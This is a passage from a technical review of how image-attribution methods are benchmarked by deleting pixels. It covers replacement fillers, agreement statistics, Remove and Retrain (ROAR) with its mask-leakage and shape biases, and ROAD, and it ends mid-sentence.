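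## Does the ranking hold when the settings or the images change?

If unnatural-looking images cause part of the drop, a different filler or patch size could change which attribution method wins. Blücher and colleagues tested this by running the benchmark in 40 versions on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They combined four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000 per image), two copies of ResNet-50 with different training, and five replacement rules:

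- the mean colour of the dataset
- a colour drawn at random from the same image
- content from a random training photograph
- an inpainted guess based on the surrounding pixels
- an inpainted guess from a diffusion model, a generative network that can paint realistic content into a gap

Each version of the benchmark ranked a random ordering and five attribution methods: saliency, saliency averaged over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) produced 23.

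Six entries can be ordered in 720 ways, so the results are far from arbitrary. The count also treats a swap between two nearly equal methods as a new ranking, and with 100 images some swaps may be noise. But the changes weren't confined to close calls. Here is how three of the methods ranked, from best to worst, under two of the fillers:

| Filler | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Training photograph | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
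| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last, depending on the filler and the direction. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone promoting a particular method could pick the version of the benchmark that favors it.

### Using random removal to judge the filler

Blücher and colleagues use the random baseline to judge which versions deserve more trust. They remove patches in random order, record the score of the original class, and call the area under the resulting curve the R-OMS score, for "reference out-of-model-scope". A high R-OMS score means the network still recognises the class with many patches missing, which they take as a sign that the altered images are reliable inputs. A benchmark that already includes a random ordering provides this score without extra runs.

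The filler affected the score most, followed by the number of patches and the network. Patch shape mattered least. Diffusion inpainting scored highest. Content from other training photographs scored low even though each patch is natural, probably because it contradicts the rest of the picture. Plain colours did better with large patches and inpainting with small ones, since a small gap is easier to fill convincingly.

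The two copies of ResNet-50 also reacted differently to the same altered images. One had standard training, and the other had a more elaborate procedure that included heavily modified training images. When mean-colour patches replaced much of the image, the second copy stayed confident in the correct class, but the first did not. We therefore can't tell whether a filler is harmless just by looking at the altered image.

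Blücher and colleagues then sorted the 40 versions by this score. MoRF rankings agreed with each other when the score was high, and LeRF rankings agreed best when it was low to medium. The correlation between a version's score and its agreement with the most common ranking was 0.79 for MoRF and 0.45 for LeRF. The most common ranking depends on which versions they chose to run, and it could be wrong.

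In the versions with the lowest reliability scores, the random ordering beat established attribution methods in both directions. Wang and Wang found something similar on VGG16, where deleting random single pixels initially lowered the model's score faster than deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order. This suggests that their setup was also unreliable, although neither study computed its reliability score.

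A high score after random removal may not show that a filler is reliable. A filler that put the original pixels back would get the highest possible score, but the benchmark would measure nothing because every attribution method would tie. A diffusion model could do this to a lesser degree. If half the patches of a dog photograph are missing at random, the model may be able to fill in more of the dog from the visible fur and ears. Blücher and colleagues describe their score as tracking how much information about the original image the network can still access. That includes information the filler restores as well as information in the intact patches.

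Some of their results suggest that restoration isn't the whole explanation. They also tested a vision transformer, which can drop patches without any filler. Its scores and internal activations with dropped patches were similar to those with diffusion inpainting. If the diffusion model had restored much of the object, inpainting should have scored noticeably higher. Restoration also can't explain the difference between the two ResNet-50s, because a patch of mean colour contains no part of the object.

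Another result shows that a high score can be misleading. Plain fillers scored higher when the patches followed the outlines of objects than with square patches. Blücher and colleagues relate this to mask leakage, because a dog-shaped hole still shows the outline of a dog. Although a low score is a useful warning, a high score therefore needs a second check, such as whether the filler pushes predictions towards a few unrelated classes.

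### Combining both directions

Using the symmetric relevance gain (the LeRF area minus the MoRF area) reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 versions to seven. These seven differed only in the order of adjacent methods near the bottom.

The improvement occurs because adding the MoRF and LeRF gains lets the direction with more room to beat the random baseline dominate the result. A low baseline leaves little room under MoRF and a lot under LeRF, and a high baseline does the opposite. Where there is little room, small disturbances can determine the ranking.

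The data fit this explanation. As the random baseline rose, the differences between methods grew under MoRF (correlation 0.88) and shrank under LeRF (−0.92). For LRP, the variance across the 40 versions was 0.0110 for the MoRF gain and 0.0128 for the LeRF gain, but only 0.0005 for their sum. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so a change of settings that lowered one raised the other by nearly as much.

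Stability doesn't show that the ranking is right, since a measure that sorted methods alphabetically would also give the same ranking in all 40 versions. When the filler is harsh, the combined score depends mainly on LeRF removal, because most of its possible range is on the LeRF side. Those are also the versions where the altered images are least reliable.

All 40 versions used one of the two ResNet-50s, so none tested VGG16. The difference between those two networks shows that training alone can change how a network reacts to a filler. If the findings apply to VGG16, they favour two of the earlier VGG16 comparisons. Schulz and colleagues used both directions, and Chormai and colleagues combined MoRF with an inpainted filler, which was one of the more consistent combinations on ResNet-50. The findings would count against MoRF tests with plain colours, such as the one by Kindermans and colleagues.

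We can compare the two-directional results directly, because Schulz and colleagues measured the same difference between areas, apart from rescaling it. Only the order within each column is meaningful:

| Method | ResNet-50, 25 patches (Blücher and colleagues) | VGG16, 14×14 tiles (Schulz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.486 |
| Occlusion | 0.33 | 0.404 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.30 | 0.455 |
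| Saliency | 0.25 | 0.362 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.453 |

The ResNet-50 row for occlusion uses PredDiff, which also removes one patch at a time. The SmoothGrad row is saliency averaged over noisy copies of the image. The LRP version used on VGG16 keeps only positive contributions.

LRP comes first in both columns, but the rest of the order changes. Occlusion rises from fourth on VGG16 to second on ResNet-50. This is consistent with the larger patches used on ResNet-50, because one patch can less easily stand in for another when there are only 25 per image. Occlusion had also gained from larger patches on VGG16. Integrated Gradients falls from third on VGG16 to last on ResNet-50, although its gap to saliency there is only 0.02. A score that is stable across fillers on one architecture can still produce a different order on another.

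In the same 25-patch comparison on the standard ResNet-50, Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values beat all of these methods, scoring 0.47 when computed with the same inpainting filler that the benchmark used. Shapley values computed with a mean-colour filler scored 0.40, which was still ahead of LRP. Matching the filler therefore explains only part of the lead. The mismatched version still had the advantage of removing the same patches as the test.

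### Do individual images agree on the ranking?

All of these rankings come from averages over many images. Tomsett and colleagues asked whether individual images would give the same order, and borrowed a statistic from psychological testing to find out. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods by their scores on that image. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the examiners agree:

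α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Negative values mean systematic disagreement.

The scale is stricter than it may look. With only two methods and many images, alpha equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the first method wins:

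| Share of images won by the better method | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 |

There is no fixed threshold, but Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. With two methods, reaching 0.65 would require the same method to win on about nine images out of ten.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and ran the tests on all 10,000 test images. The network classified 86% of them correctly. They compared four attribution methods, which were the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP that gives only positive attributions) and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. They also included an edge detector, which marks an image's outlines without using the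 network.

These are the alphas for AOPC after 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, and for the faithfulness measure that changes one pixel at a time:

| Test | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

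The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, well short of 0.65. The edge detector inflated that value, because it did consistently badly under MoRF and so made the rankings more consistent across images. With only the four real attribution methods, the highest alpha was 0.37. Stopping the perturbation earlier generally reduced agreement. After 20 pixels, alpha for MoRF was only 0.29 with mean-colour replacement and the edge detector included.

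### Why the average can be stable anyway

Tomsett and colleagues found very narrow confidence intervals around the average AOPC scores, even though the scores varied widely from image to image. Both can be true when there are many images. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. If the differences are normally distributed, A wins on only about 54% of images, and alpha is about 0.006. Yet with 10,000 images, the standard error of the average difference is 0.002, a tenth of A's lead.

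With 100 images, the standard error would be 0.02, as large as the lead, so about one sample in six would put B first. Sample size therefore matters for Blücher and colleagues' count of different rankings, which used 100 images. It matters much less for Schulz and colleagues' VGG16 comparison, which used the full ImageNet validation set.

When alphas are low, the method that wins on average may not give the best map for a particular photograph, even if the average is correct. The average ranking can still help someone choose a default method for thousands of images, if the test itself is valid. It is little help to a doctor who needs to know whether the map for one scan is accurate.

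Agreement can also be low when the measure is sound, because one method may explain frogs better while another may explain ships better. Tomsett and colleagues found that frog images had better MoRF scores than other classes but worse LeRF scores, so a different mix of classes could change the averages.

Repeating a randomised test on the same image is one way to separate such real differences from measurement noise. Gevaert and colleagues did this for Sensitivity-n, which correlates summed attributions with the drops in the model's output from removing random sets of pixels. They ran it 100 times on each of 256 images and found much less noise when they removed random sets of whole segments instead of random pixels, particularly for large images. Some inconsistency is therefore avoidable. But a deletion test with a fixed filler gives the same score every time, so repeating it can't show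 whether the differences between images are meaningful.

### When the tests contradict each other

The averages in the CIFAR-10 experiment were precise, but they depended on the test. Under MoRF, gradient times input ranked first with mean-colour replacement, and DeepSHAP ranked first with random colours. Under LeRF, the order was roughly reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last with both types of replacement.

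An edge detector doesn't use the network, so it can't explain it, and its success points to a flaw in this version of the LeRF test. Tomsett and colleagues plausibly suggest that the detector succeeds because it gives its lowest ranks to large areas of even colour, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little that helps to identify the object. The detector does poorly under MoRF because replacing all the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves its shape visible.

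Negative attributions also contributed to the reversal. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP assign negative values to some pixels, and LeRF removes the most negative ones first. If those pixels are evidence against the class, removing them should raise the score. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so the score could hardly rise on those images. Both methods did worse than random overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%.

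This matters for the symmetric relevance gain, since half of it comes from LeRF removal. Blücher and colleagues included a random ordering in their comparison but no edge detector. Adding one would be an easy way to test whether maps that only trace outlines also score well in their stable ranking.

Tomsett and colleagues also compared the tests with each other, one attribution method at a time. For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between its scores on two tests across all images:

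| Pair of tests | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF with mean colour and MoRF with random colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| MoRF and one pixel at a time | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| LeRF and one pixel at a time | −0.22 | −0.09 |

A large drop is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, so if both tests measured the quality of a map, their correlation should be negative. For DeepSHAP it is 0.77, which means that images with a large score drop under one order also tend to have a large drop under the other. This is probably because some images are easier to disrupt than others, regardless of the map. The small negative correlations in the last row have the expected sign but are too weak to show much agreement.

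Another of their results supports this reading. The MoRF scores of different attribution methods tended to rise and fall together from image to image, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67 when they left out the edge detector. A good score on one image may therefore depend as much on the image as on the attribution map.

### Other datasets, and VGG16

Tomsett and colleagues stressed that they had tested one small network, and that their results show problems that can occur but don't always. Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to eight image datasets, from MNIST digits to ImageNet, and used a wider range of attribution methods and measures. They used small convolutional networks for the simplest images and versions of ResNet for the rest, so they didn't test VGG16 either.

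Alpha was again low for most measures. It was generally highest on the two simplest datasets, but it didn't fall steadily as the images grew larger. In a worked example on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues kept measures with an alpha of at least 0.3, less than half the usual threshold. Two measures were notably consistent, and neither works by deleting pixels. One tests whether a map changes when the image changes slightly. The other pastes in a patch designed to fool the network and tests whether the map highlights it. Both measure different things from a deletion test, so they can't simply replace it.

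The best method also depended on the dataset. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image, and DeepSHAP averages this over several references, which takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images by most measures. On CIFAR-10 the two were much closer, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. Each dataset had its own trained network, so the images may not be the only cause of these differences. Either way, a result from one dataset is a poor guide to choosing a method for another.

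Gevaert and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, MoRF deletion scores with mean-colour replacement correlated at 0.87 with those from blurring and 0.85 with those from random values. They conclude that different fillers mostly give redundant information, and advise choosing one sensible filler instead of testing many. This seems to conflict with the 17 MoRF rankings that Blücher and colleagues found.

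The two results can both be true because Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlations across images for each method separately and then averaged them. Suppose switching fillers worsens method A's score by 0.1 on every image and leaves method B's unchanged. The correlation between fillers is then 1 for both methods, yet B may overtake A. High correlations of this kind show that each method scores well on much the same images whichever filler is used, but the ranking of the methods can still change.

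The same objection applies to their advice on direction. They found strong correlations between MoRF and LeRF versions of the same measure and suggest running only one to save time. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the correlation for DeepSHAP was 0.77 even though the methods ranked in roughly opposite order in the two directions. Running both is safer for comparing attribution methods.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 measures to nine attribution methods on 2,000 ImageNet images, using both VGG16 and ResNet-50. They repeated the ResNet-50 analysis on CIFAR-10. They also included three dummy maps that contain no information about the network: random values, an edge detector, and a blob in the centre of the image. The blob is a useful control because photographers tend to put the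 subject in the middle, so a map can do well just by highlighting that area.

Stassin and colleagues averaged each method's scores over the images before comparing the measures, so their correlations show directly whether two measures rank methods alike. They called two measures potentially redundant if at least 95% of the pairs of methods came out in the same order. Two pairs of measures met this standard on ImageNet, one for how simple a map is and one for how much it changes when the image changes slightly. Both pairs agreed perfectly on VGG16. Neither pair measures faithfulness, so these results don't help to choose between deletion tests. The study also reports that the dummy maps exposed limits in how reliably the measures rank methods, and that the replacement value had a significant effect on the scores, so the general concern about settings applies to VGG16 too.

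*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) also applies alpha to tests that don't remove any pixels. These tests use mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class in question, and a good map should place its positive attributions on those two. This extends the reliability check to another kind of test, so it isn't a replication of the CIFAR-10 result.

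### A recent test on breast scans

The same problems persist with newer networks. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven kinds of attribution map for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested the maps with four ways of removing patches. Three replaced the patches with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer ignore the patches.

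The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for the two strongest methods. Lower is better for an attribution method:

| Removal | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dark value | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Extreme bright value | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

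Gradient Attention Rollout follows the transformer's attention from layer to layer and uses gradients to make the map specific to a class. It narrowly beats Grad-CAM in the first row, but Grad-CAM is ahead in the next two. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement strategy. The evidence for this is weak for these two methods, because their confidence intervals overlap in every row and there were only 116 test scans.

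The change in the random column is much clearer. With the extreme dark value, random removal gives 0.355, close to the 0.33 expected from random guessing among three classes. The best method beats random removal by only 0.009 with this value, but by 0.176 with attention masking. A higher random baseline accompanies a larger separation between methods, as Blücher and colleagues found for MoRF removal on ResNet-50. So a harsh filler mainly hides the differences between methods on this network.

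Poolpol and colleagues also changed where the test stops. With attention masking, the two leading methods tied at 0.336 over the whole curve. Over the first 30% of the removal, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.110 against 0.117, but the intervals again overlapped. Differences this small are hard to interpret in this study because another method's deletion score under attention masking is 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

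Some attention-based maps are the same whichever class the user asks about, while Grad-CAM produces a different map for each class. To compare the two kinds more fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over all three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random order's 0.512, and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. A simple map of the last layer's attention scored 0.407, about level with Gradient Attention Rollout and well ahead of Grad-CAM, both of which had been leaders before the averaging.

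Poolpol and colleagues suggest that part of the lead of class-specific methods comes from information about the class rather than from locating evidence better. They acknowledge that averaging is a crude way to remove that information, and it may have damaged Grad-CAM's maps in other ways.

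## Does retraining the network on altered images repair the test?

If a network responds badly to holes because it has never seen any, one remedy is to train it on images with holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called the procedure Remove and Retrain (ROAR). For one attribution method and one removal fraction, it works like this:

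1. Train a network on the original images and use it to compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, up to the chosen fraction.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Record the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. The new network has seen mean-coloured pixels throughout its training, so they should no longer confuse it. If its accuracy still falls, removing the original pixels has probably taken away information about the class.

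Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and averaged the accuracy of five networks retrained at each level. Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. The images therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the class.

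They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, along with SmoothGrad and two relatives of it, each using 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. They also ran the test in the other direction, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. Here are some of the ImageNet results, in percent:

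| Ordering | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad on the gradient | 10.4 | 53.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |

The paper's best-known result, in the removal column, is that three widely used methods do worse than a random ordering, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared do far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad generally does no better than random. Results on the other two collections were similar. Hooker and colleagues write that the three widely used methods do worse than random at every fraction of pixels removed, but in their full results Guided Backpropagation narrowly beats random on all three collections when only 10% are removed.

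Part of the poor result comes from ranking pixels by signed attribution, which meant that pixels with large negative values were removed last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, which ranks pixels by magnitude, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Dropping the sign also raised the gradient method's score in Schulz and colleagues' test on VGG16. But the sign can't explain the large lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared.

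For these seven orderings, the "keep" column exactly reverses the ranking. With 30% of the pixels kept, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared beat random, at about 70% against 67%, but still trail the gradient's 71.5%. Hooker and colleagues consider keeping pixels a weaker test because most methods get similar scores. But the reversal means retraining doesn't remove the conflict between most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF).

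ROAR also takes a lot of compute. The study covered 18 sets of maps, five fractions, two directions and three collections, which makes 540 altered datasets. Training five networks on each took 2,700 runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs for eight methods and used the small CIFAR-10 images because ImageNet would have taken too much compute. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) made the same choice for the same reason. Applying ROAR to the VGG16 rankings would mean training VGG16 from scratch for every method, fraction and repetition.

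### The new network can use what the old one ignored

The retrained network differs from the one the maps explain. Suppose every photograph of a train shows a locomotive and rails, either of which is enough to identify the class, and the original network uses only the rails. A faithful map highlights the rails. ROAR then removes the rails from the training images, the new network learns to recognise locomotives, and accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful map scores badly. A map that highlights both objects scores better, even though the locomotive had no influence on the original network.

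Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They test several fractions of removed pixels because they expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy of the information is gone. This helps if the map ranks the redundant copies highly. But a faithful map of a network that does not use locomotives need not rank them highly, so the drop may come only when nearly the whole image is gone.

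"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also tests ROAR on artificial data, and this check has a similar problem. The data had 16 features. All of them contained a shared disturbance, but only four also depended on the label. The paper fitted a linear model and removed the other twelve features first, which it treats as the worst possible ranking. The original model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to be removed, and the paper counts this as a success for ROAR.

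But the original model needs the twelve features to cancel the disturbance, as in Kindermans and colleagues' example with two inputs, so removing them damages its prediction. The retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the remaining four. ROAR correctly shows that the twelve features contain no information about the label on their own, but that doesn't mean the original model could do without them.

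Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case where even a large drop in accuracy gives no information about the network. Each image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. The map highlights whichever pixel the network and the attribution method treat as important. If it highlights the second pixel, removing that pixel leaves the first one intact, so the retrained accuracy is perfect and the map scores badly. A fixed map that always highlights the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing that pixel reduces accuracy to chance, yet this map contains no information about any network.

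ROAR therefore measures how much class information the data still contains after these pixels are removed. This may also be a reasonable guide to what a network uses, if the network has learned to use most of the available evidence. It is a poor guide for a network that relies on a shortcut, which is when people particularly want an explanation.

### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the blanked-out areas. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem and gives the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out, but the blank area is on the same side as the object was. The new network can therefore classify every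 image correctly from the position of the blank area, and the good map receives the worst possible score.

To separate the two sources of information, let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after those pixels are filled. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. I(A;B|D) is the same reduction when D is already known.

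Together, the altered image and the mask reveal a certain amount about the class. We can count the image's share first and then add what the mask contributes, or start with the mask and add what the image contributes. The total is the same either way:

I(x′;C) + I(C;M|x′) = I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M)

Moving one term to the other side gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

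The terms mean the following:

- I(x′;C) is what the altered image reveals about the class. It limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit allows the best possible classifier an accuracy between 75% and 89%.
- I(C;x′|M) is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. This is the information in the remaining pixels, and it is what ROAR is supposed to measure.
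- I(C;M) is what the mask reveals about the class by itself.
- I(C;M|x′) is what the mask adds for someone who already has the altered image. Rong and colleagues call it the mitigator, because it offsets the information in the mask.

If the holes are plainly visible, anyone with the altered image can already see the mask, so the mitigator is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the left-or-right example, suppose the map removes the whole object and the background is the same for both classes. The values in bits are then:

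| | Visible hole | Perfectly hidden hole |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the remaining pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Information in the mask | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigator | 0 | 1 |
| Total in the altered image | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 50% |

Both columns use the same map and mask. Changing only the filler moves the map's score from the worst possible to the best.

Mask leakage can also make a useless map look good. If a method always removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, a retrained network can predict the class from the mask. In a LeRF test, where high accuracy counts as good, this map would get a perfect score.

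Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values, to measure how much the masks reveal. The masks came from eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. Accuracy reached almost 80% with the best masks, compared with about 85% for full images. Another small network could identify the mean-coloured pixels almost without error, so a network can easily detect which pixels ROAR removed. These results suggest that mask leakage can strongly affect ROAR scores, at least on CIFAR-10.

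### Filling the holes from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues therefore looked for a filler that hides the mask. Their noisy linear imputation assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to one, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones because they are closer. If the direct neighbours have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the diagonal ones 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, the missing pixel gets 2.3/6 + 2.6/12 = 0.6.

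When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation, so the method solves all the equations together. Suppose two adjacent pixels are missing at a vertical boundary, where all the pixels to the left have the value 0.2 and all those to the right have the value 0.8. The left pixel is then 0.267 plus a sixth of the right one, and the right pixel is 0.567 plus a sixth of the left one. The solution is about 0.37 and 0.63, so the sharp boundary becomes gradual.

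Finally, the method adds a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, every filled pixel would be an exact average of its neighbours, and a network could learn to recognise that pattern.

This hides the mask because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones. The network that looks for filled pixels made many more mistakes with this filler, but it still did better than it could have if the mask were perfectly hidden. A generative network hid the mask even better, but it needed its own training and sometimes added new features, such as markings on a dog.

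Rong and colleagues then asked whether retraining was still necessary. They ranked the eight methods with and without it and compared the rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation:

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
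| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |

With the new filler, the rankings with and without retraining are similar, so Rong and colleagues recommend skipping the retraining. They call this test Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Nearly all of the time saved comes from skipping the retraining. A test with mean-colour filling and no retraining took 18 seconds.

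The filler also changed which methods did well. With mean-colour filling and retraining, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of the four methods in its family under MoRF and best under LeRF. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked best under both.

### When two tests agree

The correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 support using ROAD as a less compute-intensive substitute for retraining with the same filler. They don't show that either version ranks the methods by faithfulness, because both use the same maps, masks and filled images and can therefore share errors.

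They also don't show that the network handles the filled images normally. For the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients under MoRF, the original network's accuracy was 46% with half the pixels replaced, and the retrained network's was 68%. With 90% replaced, the figures were 25% and 60%. The original network may be reacting to the unnatural filler, or the retrained one may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored. A rank correlation can't distinguish these explanations, because it is high whenever the methods keep the same order.

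The eight methods are also variants of only two, and none is a coarse method like Grad-CAM or a propagation rule like layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). When Rong and colleagues repeated the study with ResNet-50 on Food-101, which has much larger images, the rankings with and without retraining still agreed well. But without retraining, MoRF and LeRF agreed slightly less with the new filler than with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves are often very close on this dataset, which makes the rankings less stable. Even so, ROAD's improved consistency on CIFAR-10 may not extend to photographs of the size VGG16 uses.

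### Retraining favours solid regions

Song and colleagues found a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred attribution maps before sorting the pixels, using either a Gaussian filter or a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby. The data processing inequality from information theory guarantees that neither filter can add information about the network to the map, because neither has access to the image or the network.

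The 2026 workshop version of the paper reports tests on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and bird photographs (CUB-200), using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. With nine kinds of map and three removal fractions, there were 81 comparisons for each filter. Blurring improved the average score in most of them:

| Test | Largest nearby value | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

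Some of the improvements were small. Blurring may also help for a legitimate reason, because averaging out noise can make the information in the map easier to extract by sorting, even though blurring can't add information. A better score after blurring therefore doesn't prove that the test is flawed.

A comparison of two random orderings is more convincing, because neither contains any information about a network. One removed random single pixels from the bird photographs, and the other removed one random rectangle of the same total area. Retrained accuracy was as follows:

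| Share removed | Single pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is a far better explanation than the random pixels. A retrained network can probably infer the value of an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a bird's head from the rest of the photograph. Across the unblurred maps, the scatter of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal fraction. This correlation doesn't prove that scatter affects ROAR accuracy, because more accurate maps could also happen to have less scattered masks.

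Without retraining, the test seems to have the opposite bias, favoring methods that highlight scattered pixels. Wang and Wang found that altering scattered pixels lowered VGG16's score faster than altering solid regions did. Retraining may therefore replace one bias with the other.

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may also succeed because of the shape of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods appear to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels spread more widely over the image. Their random baseline removes single pixels, so a method that removes solid regions can beat it easily. The difference in shape may also explain the reversal when only 10% of the pixels are kept, because a thin sample of the whole image can reveal more about the class than one solid piece of it. A random rectangle would have been a useful second baseline.

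The CIFAR-10 results in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* fit this pattern. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the information bottleneck method (IBA) and a finer-grained version of it. Smoothing the finer-grained maps made their performance similar to Grad-CAM's.

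### Keep the important pixels and retrain less

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) object that ROAR requires a map to identify every feature that could help with the task. A map should show only what the network uses, so the remaining pixels may still contain plenty of class information.

They are particularly concerned about pixels with negative attributions, which ROAR removes last and which can lie on the object. For example, a bird's wing might raise the logit for "kite" by 1 and the logit for "eagle" by 2. If the two classes were previously tied, the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so a correct map of that probability gives the wing a negative value. ROAR then leaves the wing in the picture, and the retrained network uses it to recognise kites.

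They propose several changes:

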